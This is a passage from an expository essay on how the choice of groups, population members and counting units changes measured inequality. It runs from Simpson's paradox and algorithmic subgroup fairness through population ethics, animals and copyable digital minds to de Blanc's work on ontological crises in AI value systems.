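The between-country share may not keep falling. The World Bank estimates that changes between countries raised global inequality by 3.3% in 2020, during the pandemic, while changes within countries lowered it by 1.2%. Paul and Sumner find that both kinds of inequality have been roughly flat since about 2015. They also find that the earlier convergence depended on China and India. Without them, the Gini coefficient for countries' average incomes, weighted by population, rose from about 0.55 in 1990 to over 0.62 in 2024.

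Countries are only one way to group people. When Milanovic divides the world of 1980 into 33 blocs, the between-group part of inequality is 0.62, compared with 0.67 when he uses every country with data. His survey data also treat rural and urban China, India and Indonesia as separate "countries". The World Inequality Report's *Global Economic Inequality* uses eight world regions and notes that users of its database can regroup countries by their own criteria.

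### Men and women at Berkeley

A population can also be divided in two ways at once, so that each person belongs to one group by sex, for example, and another by university department. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study. However, individual departments made most of the decisions, and the pattern was different in the six largest.

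| Department | Men who applied | Men admitted | Women who applied | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Women had a higher admission rate in four of the six departments and only slightly lower rates in the other two. They did worse overall because they mostly applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. About 51% of the men applied to departments A and B, but 7% of the women did. If men and women had each applied to the six departments in the same proportions as all applicants together, and each department's admission rates for men and for women had stayed the same, 39% of the men and 43% of the women would have been admitted.

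This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern in the combined data disappears or reverses within the groups. The statistician Peter Bickel and his colleagues analysed the university's figures in 1975 and concluded that the overall gap was misleading as evidence that departments were biased.

The finer partition is not always the right one. Suppose a single committee had assigned applicants to departments and had sent most women to the ones with few places. The table could look the same, but comparing applicants department by department would hide the discrimination. Whether to divide by department depends on how applicants came to be in those departments. Even at Berkeley, the overall gap would be relevant to the question of why the university had so few places in the subjects that women chose.

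### Equal by sex and by race

At Berkeley, the overall figures showed a gap that most departments' figures did not. Smaller groups can also show a gap that the overall figures do not. Suppose a lender has the same number of applicants in each combination of sex and race, and accepts them at the following rates.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race a | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Race b | 0% | 100% | 50% |
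| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The lender satisfies demographic parity by sex and by race, but rejects every woman of race a and every man of race b. In 2018, the computer scientist Michael Kearns and his colleagues named this *fairness gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one side. According to Matsui Smola and Smola, this work shows that auditing a few subgroups can miss unfairness in others.

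Checking every combination of attributes quickly becomes difficult as attributes are added. If an auditor records ten yes-or-no attributes, there are 1,024 possible combinations of all ten. Suppose each combination contains 25 applicants and the lender gives every applicant a 50% chance of acceptance. About 44 of the combinations will have acceptance rates at least 20 points from 50% by luck.

Kearns and colleagues propose *subgroup fairness*. The auditor chooses a large class of groups definable by simple rules and multiplies each group's gap from the overall rate by the group's share of the population. The result must be below a fixed tolerance for every group in the class. In the example above, each combination has a gap of 50 points and a quarter of the population, so it scores 0.125. The weighting prevents tiny groups from causing false alarms, but it gives them less protection. A group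 with 1% of the population scores only 0.005 even if the lender rejects all its members.

The sample needed grows slowly with the number of groups. With ten yes-or-no attributes, an auditor can define 59,049 groups by requiring a yes or a no on each attribute, or ignoring it. By a standard statistical bound, a random sample of about 73,000 people is enough to estimate every score to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, if the overall acceptance rate is known. Twenty attributes define about 3.5 billion groups, but about 128,000 people are enough. Halving the margin of error, however, quadruples the required sample.

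Computation is the harder problem. An auditor can't check billions of groups one by one, so it has to search for the worst-treated group. Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is as hard as a learning problem that computer scientists consider intractable in the worst case, even for groups with simple definitions. They therefore searched with ordinary learning methods, which can miss the worst-treated group. They set up training as a game in which one algorithm proposes a classifier and another looks for the group that the classifier treats worst, until neither can do much better.

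*Multicalibration*, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in the same year, applies a similar idea to risk scores. It requires scores to be approximately calibrated within every large enough group in a chosen collection, including groups that overlap. Suppose 1,000 people have a score of 0.8 and 800 of them reoffend, but only 50 of the 100 young women among them do. The score is calibrated overall but much too high for the young women. A multicalibration algorithm lowers their score to 0.5, then looks for another group with a large error.

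The process must end, because each correction makes the scores more accurate. If a group makes up a share m of the population and its scores are wrong by α on average, correcting them lowers the population's average squared error by at least mα². That error can't start above 1, so there can be at most 1/(mα²) corrections, which is 40,000 if m is 1% and α is 0.05. But finding each group to correct requires the same kind of search as an audit.

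Multicalibration partly answers Hu's objection to calibration, because the score is approximately calibrated for young women as a group if they are among the groups it covers. But someone still has to choose those groups, and the conflict between calibration and equal error rates remains.

When base rates differ between two groups, removing all information about group membership from the data, so that any model using the data would be fair, also removes all the data's predictive value. Matsui Smola and Smola proved this in 2026 for features that reveal nothing about a person's group, either overall or among people with the same true outcome. Removing only some of the information can preserve some predictive value, but the more the base rates differ, the more fairness designers must give up to keep the same amount. The result concerns a single pair of groups, so designers who found a successful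 compromise between men and women would still have to check other ways of dividing the population.

### Which groups should count?

Someone who agrees with Temkin that only individuals matter morally can say that no partition has moral weight of its own. On this view, the inequality among the six people is equally bad in the low-and-high and mixed partitions. A gap between groups may still be useful evidence of discrimination against individuals, or of where help would do the most good. But it is harder to explain what is wrong with the lender who accepts half of all applicants by their combination of sex and race, since a lender who chose half of them by their birthdays could produce the same list of outcomes. The individualist can reply that the lender's reasons are wrong, but then has less basis for objecting to a gap that nobody intended.

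Another answer divides people by circumstances they didn't choose. The economist John Roemer calls people with the same circumstances, such as sex, race and parents' education, a *type*. On his account, inequality between types is unfair, while inequality within a type may reflect effort. Economists using this approach often measure unequal opportunity by the between-type part of the mean log deviation, an index of inequality. Splitting types further never lowers the between-type part, so leaving out a relevant circumstance can only make unequal opportunity look smaller. But if we also count talent and temperament as circumstances, nearly everyone becomes a separate type, and nearly all inequality counts as unfair.

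Country of birth is also an unchosen circumstance, so on this view the between-country part of global inequality is clearly unfair. Nagel argued instead, in 2005, that the demands of equality apply among people who live under the same state, because the state imposes its rules in all their names. Those who agree would object mainly to inequality within countries, though they can still think rich countries should relieve poverty abroad. Both sides could accept Milanovic's 55% and disagree about whether it measures most of the injustice or something else.

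Others look to the role a group plays in society. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen focuses on *socially salient* groups, where perceived membership affects how people treat each other in many areas of life. Race and sex qualify, but eye colour usually doesn't. Lazar and Stone's appeal to past injustice points to a narrower set of groups. Both approaches explain why a court should care more about unequal error rates by race than by month of birth. But they give less protection to people whom an algorithm disadvantages because of a combination of traits that nobody has noticed before. Each of these people loses as much as a member of a recognized group would, but is less likely to face the same treatment elsewhere.

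Established categories can also be too broad. In 1976, five Black women sued General Motors over layoffs based on seniority. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, so Black women were among the first to lose their jobs. The court rejected the plaintiffs' sex discrimination claim, partly because General Motors had hired white women before that date, and it would not let them combine race and sex in a single claim. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw used the case in 1989 to introduce the term *intersectionality*, arguing that Black women can face discrimination that doesn't show up when race and sex are examined separately. Social salience supports including Black women as a separate group, because employers and others recognized and treated them as one, but it doesn't justify including all 59,049 groups that an auditor can define with ten attributes.

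## What changes when a population gains members or its units are counted differently?

Adding people to a population, or counting it by a different unit, changes the list of well-being levels and so can change how unequal the population is. Redrawing the groups within a population leaves that list, and therefore overall inequality, the same. Each half of the Divided World is perfectly equal, but the two halves together have a Gini coefficient of 0.167. Their combined total well-being, by contrast, is the sum of their separate totals.

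### Adding a badly-off person

If a seventh person, G, joins the six people at a level of 5, the Gini coefficient rises from 0.241 to 0.317. Parfit called this kind of change *mere addition*, if we assume that any life above zero is worth living and that G's existence affects nobody else. An egalitarian who objects to the extra inequality has to accept that it would have been in one respect better if G had never lived. This resembles the Levelling Down Objection, in which the egalitarian has to accept that removing inequality is in one respect better even when it helps nobody.

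Parfit thought that inequality produced by mere addition doesn't make an outcome worse. Someone who accepts this can't judge inequality from a list of levels alone, because they also need to know who would have existed under the alternative. If G would otherwise have existed at 30, a fall to 5 would produce the same seven levels, but the inequality would then count against the outcome.

Arrhenius (2013), in *Egalitarian Concerns and Population Change*, asks how populations of different sizes rank if we care only about equality, setting aside whether mere addition is good overall. He starts with two measures from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. The *total difference* is the sum of the gaps between all pairs of people, and the *average difference* is that total divided by the number of pairs. The two measures always rank populations of the same size in the same order, but they can rank populations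 of different sizes differently.

| Population | Unequal pairs | Equal pairs | Total difference | Average difference | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.167 |
| 10, 20, 20 | 2 | 1 | 20 | 6.67 | 0.133 |
| 10, 10, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 8 | 7 | 80 | 5.33 | 0.133 |
| One at 10, 999 at 20 | 999 | 498,501 | 9,990 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |

The third population is two copies of the second, so by the population principle the two are equally unequal. Their Gini coefficients are also equal, but the total difference quadruples and the average difference falls. Arrhenius rejects the population principle here. He thinks the larger population is worse because more people are badly off and have complaints.

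He also thinks the last population is better than the first, since almost everyone in it is equal. The total difference gives the opposite result. But he judges the second population worse than the first, because one equal pair doesn't make up for having twice as many unequal pairs. The average difference and the Gini don't rank them this way. His solution is *positive egalitarianism*, on which unequal pairs make a population worse and equal pairs make it better. He doesn't specify the weights. A simple version gives one point for each equal pair and subtracts the total difference. The four populations then score −10, −19, −73 and 488,511, which matches all his judgements.

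Positive egalitarianism may also help with a problem that Temkin raised for his own theory and named the *Repellent Conclusion* (he spelled it "Repellant"). If complaints simply add up, enough tiny gaps are worse than any given number of huge ones. For example, two people at 10 and 100 have a total difference of 90, while forty people, half at 200 and half at 200.5, have a total pairwise difference of 200. If each equal pair adds a point and the differences are subtracted, the forty people score 180 and the two people score −90, so the forty now rank as better. But this result depends on the weights. In a population split evenly between two levels, unequal pairs always outnumber equal ones, so with a gap of 1 instead of 0.5, 200 people would score −100, which is again worse than −90.

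One odd implication of the view is that twenty people at the same level are better than ten, as far as equality is concerned, because they form 190 equal pairs instead of 45. Arrhenius replies that the larger group isn't *more equal*, only better in the way egalitarians should care about. He is less sure about lives not worth living, because the view implies that adding miserable people could be an improvement in one respect. He also suggests giving near-equality some positive value, so that (9, 10) has positive value and (8, 10) is neutral. This would avoid a sudden jump in value when a tiny gap closes.

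### Priority when numbers vary

Prioritarians face a choice that doesn't arise when the same people exist in every outcome. Adding a constant to the function g then makes no difference, but when numbers vary, each new person brings the constant with them. The function −1/w, which favoured the city in Nagel's case, is negative at every level above zero. A prioritarian who summed it across populations of different sizes would have to say that adding anyone, however happy, makes the world worse. We therefore need a function that is zero where a life is neutral, such as

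g(w) = 1 − e^(−w/100)

Parfit thought that prioritarianism doesn't apply when different people would exist in different outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three versions that do cover these cases. *Total prioritarianism* adds up g(w) for everyone who exists. *Average prioritarianism* divides that sum by the number of people. *Critical-level prioritarianism* adds up g(w) − g(l), where l is a level above zero that an added life must exceed to improve the outcome.

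The usual test is the *Repugnant Conclusion*, the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. In the table, an excellent life scores 100, a life barely worth living scores 1, and the critical level is 10.

| Version | Can enough people at 1 be better than ten billion at 100? | Does adding someone at 5 improve the outcome? |
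|---|---|---|
| Total | Yes, if there are more than about 635 billion | Always |
| Average | No | Only if it raises the average of g |
| Critical-level | No | Never |

Total utilitarianism also implies the Repugnant Conclusion, but only with more than 1,000 billion people at well-being 1. Total prioritarianism therefore implies the stronger *Super-repugnant Conclusion*, in which the larger population is better despite having less total well-being. Total prioritarianism does better when lives are bad. For a population at −1 to be worse than ten billion people at −100, it must exceed 1,000 billion on a utilitarian view, but about 1,710 billion with this g. Adding someone at −50 lowers the total prioritarian score by 0.65, while adding someone at 50 raises it by only 0.39. This fits a common view that preventing miserable lives matters more than creating happy ones.

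Average and critical-level prioritarianism avoid the Repugnant Conclusion but imply what Arrhenius (2009), in *Population ethics*, calls the *sadistic conclusion*, that it can be better to add miserable lives than happy ones. If ten people are at 100, adding one person at −10 lowers the average of g to 0.565, while adding ten people at 50 lowers it to 0.513. On the critical-level view, adding one person at −10 lowers the score by 0.200, but adding five at 5 lowers it by 0.232. The critical-level view also implies that about 600 billion people at 11 are better than ten billion at 100, so it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only if a life at 11 is reasonably good.

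Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, point to formal proofs that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion requires giving up some other plausible principle. Separability is one such principle. Total and critical-level prioritarianism add up one term per person, so they remain outside the strict class of distribution-level values. Average prioritarianism enters that class once membership varies, because the value of adding someone at welfare level 5 then depends on how everyone else fares, including people long dead, such as ancient Egyptians.

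### Animals as members

The Stanford Encyclopedia's discussion takes the population to be all human persons, though it describes leaving out animals as a problem. Matthew Adler defends the restriction. According to Morreale's *Distributive Justice and Animal Welfare* (2021), Adler thinks we can harm an animal but can't treat it unfairly, because animals cannot deliberate about norms. Morreale replies that theories of this kind start from the value of welfare, and animals have welfare too.

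Adding members to a population can create so much inequality that differences among the original members barely affect the total. If we add 60 mice at level 1 to the original six people, the Gini coefficient rises from 0.241 to 0.676, and nearly 98% of the total difference comes from gaps between people and mice. Giving all six people the same level, 30, would then lower the coefficient only to 0.659. So anyone measuring inequality must settle who belongs to the population before deciding how much human inequality matters. A prioritarian can compare two policies that affect only people without counting the mice, but has to give the mice strong priority whenever a policy could help them.

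These figures assume that we can measure the welfare of mice and people on one scale. Morreale notes that this is hard if welfare consists of satisfied preferences because, as Nils Holtug points out, human preferences are more numerous and sophisticated. It is easier for physical pain, since the nervous systems of mammals are similar in that respect.

Pacheco Faria (2014), in *Equality, Priority and Nonhuman Animals*, argues that egalitarians and prioritarians must both give priority to animals, because animals are the worst off. The Uehiro Centre's *If you're an egalitarian, how come you're a speciesist?* counts more than 60 billion land animals in the food industry alone. It also reports that the philosopher Peter Vallentyne called the resulting duty to transfer substantial resources from people to animals the "Problematic Conclusion". Vallentyne proposed equalizing *fortune*, which is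 well-being relative to an individual's cognitive capacities. A simple version would divide each individual's well-being by the highest level they could reach. A mouse at 4 out of a possible 5 would have a fortune of 0.8, and a person at 60 out of 100 would have 0.6, so the person would count as worse off.

The adjustment would also apply to people with severe cognitive disabilities, so a person at 4 out of a possible 5 would count as more fortunate than someone at 60 out of a possible 100. Few egalitarians would accept that, and exempting all humans would bring back the distinction by species that the adjustment was meant to avoid.

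The philosopher Shelly Kagan concludes instead that animals have a lower moral status than people. If their status were equal, he argues, the gap between people and mice would be as troubling as a similar gap between men and women, and we might have to leave expensive cheese out for mice. In *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, Crummett (2021) responds with fantasy stories in which elves have minds like ours but live for centuries. Readers don't think society should favour humans to make up for their shorter lives, and Crummett suggests this is because we tend to discount inequalities with natural causes. If we are right to discount them, the gap between people and mice isn't objectionable even if their status is equal. Otherwise, our intuition about mice is unreliable too, so Kagan can't use it as evidence of their lower status.

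The argument removes one reason for ranking animals below people, but it doesn't show how much the gap matters. The condition of farm animals couldn't be excused as natural, since people cause it. Equal status needn't mean spending most of our resources on mice. Crummett cites *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?* (2020) for the point that we can often give people much larger benefits, which may outweigh smaller benefits to worse-off animals.

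The problem remains even if we set equality aside. In O'Brien's *Totalism, Animals and the Repugnant Conclusion*, the view that more total welfare is always better implies that enough animals with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of happier people. On that view, we should find out which species turns resources into welfare most efficiently.

### Counting households and persons

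If two households have incomes of 10 and 50 per person and we count each household once, the mean log deviation is 0.294. Counting persons gives the same answer only if the households are the same size. The table shows the results when one or both households are couples.

| Who is a couple? | Entries | Mean log deviation | Gini | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither household | 10, 50 | 0.294 | 0.333 | 40 |
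| The richer one | 10, 50, 50 | 0.226 | 0.242 | 80 |
| The poorer one | 10, 10, 50 | 0.311 | 0.381 | 80 |
| Both | 10, 10, 50, 50 | 0.294 | 0.333 | 160 |

We can write the index so that the count is explicit. If mᵢ is the number of entries at level wᵢ, M is the total number of entries and μ is the average across all of them,

MLD = Σᵢ (mᵢ/M) ln(μ/wᵢ)

Only the shares mᵢ/M matter, so doubling every mᵢ changes nothing, but doubling just one changes both the shares and the average. The choice between counting households or persons therefore matters when household size varies with income.

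The calculation also assumes that each member of the richer couple has 50. If 50 is the couple's joint income and they split it equally, the entries are 10, 25 and 25, and the index falls to 0.082. Anyone who replaces one unit with two has to know whether each new unit keeps the old unit's full level or gets only part of it.

### Whole lives and stages of life

The philosopher Dennis McKerlie discussed cases in which two people change places during their lives. Like Temkin's two servants of God, they have equally good lives overall but are never equally well off at any one time. The table compares this arrangement with two others. Each person's life has two stages, and the level of the whole life is the sum of the levels of its stages.

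| Arrangement | First person | Second person | Inequality between lives | Inequality at each time | Sum of square roots, lives | Sum of square roots, stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They change places | 10, then 50 | 50, then 10 | 0 | 0.294 | 15.49 | 20.47 |
| They never change places | 10, then 10 | 50, then 50 | 0.294 | 0.294 | 14.47 | 20.47 |
| They are always equal | 30, then 30 | 30, then 30 | 0 | 0 | 15.49 | 21.91 |

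Someone who compares whole lives can't distinguish the first arrangement from the third, and someone who compares people only at each time can't distinguish the first from the second. Most people probably think all three differ and the second is the worst. Reaching that conclusion requires caring about both whole lives and their stages, as Temkin does.

Prioritarians have the same choice, as the last two columns show. Applying priority to stages can, awkwardly, rank a steady life above one with more total well-being, even when only one person is involved. With square roots, 28 in both stages scores 10.58, while 10 followed by 50 scores 10.23, although the totals are 56 and 60. This resembles the objection that the ex post rule favours the wrong treatment for Anandi, but here the conflict is between parts of one life instead of possible futures.

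Counting life stages instead of whole lives can also reverse the effect of a longer life on measured inequality. If two people each live for one stage, one at 10 and the other at 50, the mean log deviation is 0.294. If the better-off person lives for a second stage at 50, the lifetime totals are 10 and 100, and the index rises to 0.553. But if we count each stage separately, the values are 10, 50 and 50, and the index falls to 0.226.

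### Minds that can be copied

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider AI systems that are conscious and have interests. Such minds could be easy to copy exactly, so they might outnumber humans within a fraction of a human lifetime. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether a copy is a new person or another instance of the same one, a doubt that rarely arises when counting the people in a room.

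Measured inequality can depend heavily on whether copies of a digital mind count as separate people. Suppose a human is at 10 and a digital mind is at 50, which gives a mean log deviation of 0.294. If each copy is a new person, the index falls to 0.226 with two such minds, 0.078 with nine and 0.008 with 99. If all the copies count as one person with a single entry, it stays at 0.294. The human remains at 10 in both cases. An agent trying to reduce the mean log deviation could therefore succeed by copying the best-off mind, provided the copies count separately. Copying the worst-off mind would also work eventually, since the index rises to 0.311 with two minds at 10 and one at 50 but falls to 0.176 with nine at 10.

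By contrast, the total difference rises from 40 to 3,960 with 99 digital minds at 50, and on Temkin's account the human's complaint grows by the same factor. Arrhenius's question about adding better-off people then becomes practical, because somebody could quickly add that many digital minds.

The speed at which a mind runs raises a similar problem. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if a digital mind experiences thousands of years in one calendar year, its own time is the right measure of how much well-being it gains from living longer. Counting stages of life by experienced time instead of calendar time would give that mind thousands of entries instead of one.

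If digital minds can multiply, equal stipends can become too small for humans to live on. Suppose a state pays out 1,000 units a month to ten humans, who each need at least 20 to survive. Each gets 100. If 90 digital minds join, everyone gets 10, which is too little for a human but might be plenty for a digital mind. Counting equal benefits equally, whoever receives them, could be even worse for the humans. Most of the money would then go to digital minds, because the amount a human needs to live for a day may give a digital mind a year of life. Shulman and Bostrom think avoiding this outcome would require either favouring humans or limiting how fast digital minds reproduce.

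Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes copies of themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. A mind and its copies would then count as one unit, which would remove the incentive to win elections by copying. The same rule would be much harder to defend for well-being, because if nine copies are each conscious and in pain, counting them as one would ignore eight of them. Shulman and Bostrom also endorse the principle that beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, however they came to exist.

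### Carrying a value into a new ontology

An agent may discover that it has been using the wrong units. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asks what happens when an agent replaces its world model, or *ontology*, but its goal still refers to the old one. In his example, an agent must keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, it no longer knows what its goal requires.

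His proposal covers models with a finite number of states. At each step, the agent acts, the world enters a new state with some probability, and the agent observes something. The agent's utility function U gives a value to each state of the old model. De Blanc looks for a map φ that gives, for each new state s, the probability φ(t | s) that it corresponds to each old state t. The value of the new state is then the average of the old values:

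U′(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) U(t)

To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a map from old states to new ones, and chooses the two maps together. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as it would by using the new model directly. The same should hold in the other direction. The two models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and minimizes the sum of the mismatches.

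He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then learns it has five. The best map from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and split the new middle position almost evenly between the two old middle positions. The agent still wanted to be at the right-hand end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. Colthurst (2013) objected that the translated utility would jump in steps where many new states correspond to one old state, but a reply pointed out that the probabilities in φ can change gradually.

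De Blanc doesn't discuss populations or units, so applying his method to the counting example goes beyond his proposal. Suppose an agent's old model contains two minds, at 10 and 50, and its utility is minus the mean log deviation. It then learns that the mind at 50 is two identical minds that always run in step, each at 50. This changes neither what any action does nor what the agent observes, so the two models have the same structure, and de Blanc requires φ to match their states one to one. The new state (10, 50, 50) corresponds to the old state (10, 50), so the agent still scores inequality at 0.294. Counting the minds separately would give 0.226. If the mind at 10 had turned out to be two instead, φ would still give 0.294, but the separate count would give 0.311.

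The map always assigns a value to the new state, but it keeps the old count whether or not that count was right. To set the numbers mᵢ in the formula, the agent also needs a correspondence between units, which records that one old mind is now two and what level each of them has. The correspondence doesn't determine whether identical minds should count as two persons or one. That is a moral question, and the agent can't settle it from the transitions or the observations.

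A finer model can also reveal inequality that the old one left out. Suppose the agent used to represent three households, each averaging 30 per person, and now represents the six people in them, who have between 10 and 50 each. Mapping the new states to the old ones still gives an inequality of zero. It would also give zero if all six people had 30, so the agent would have no reason to prefer either distribution. Knowing who belongs to which household would let it calculate inequality between persons, but only if its designers had cared about persons and used households as a stand-in.

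A map that gives probabilities also creates a problem for anyone who cares about fairness ex ante. Suppose a new state has an even chance of corresponding to (10, 50) or (50, 10). De Blanc's formula averages the value of the two old states, which gives an inequality of 0.294. If we first average each person's level, both are at 30 and inequality is zero. To average by person, the agent must know that the first entry in both lists refers to the same person, so it needs to match units between states of the same model as well as between the two models.

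A value that depends on what each member has already received also needs a rule for the tally a new member starts with. If a digital mind has received 100 units and someone then copies it, the copy could start at zero, like any late joiner, or at the original's 100. An agent that gives the next unit to whoever has the lowest tally will serve the copy first if it starts at zero, but may serve it last if it starts at 100.
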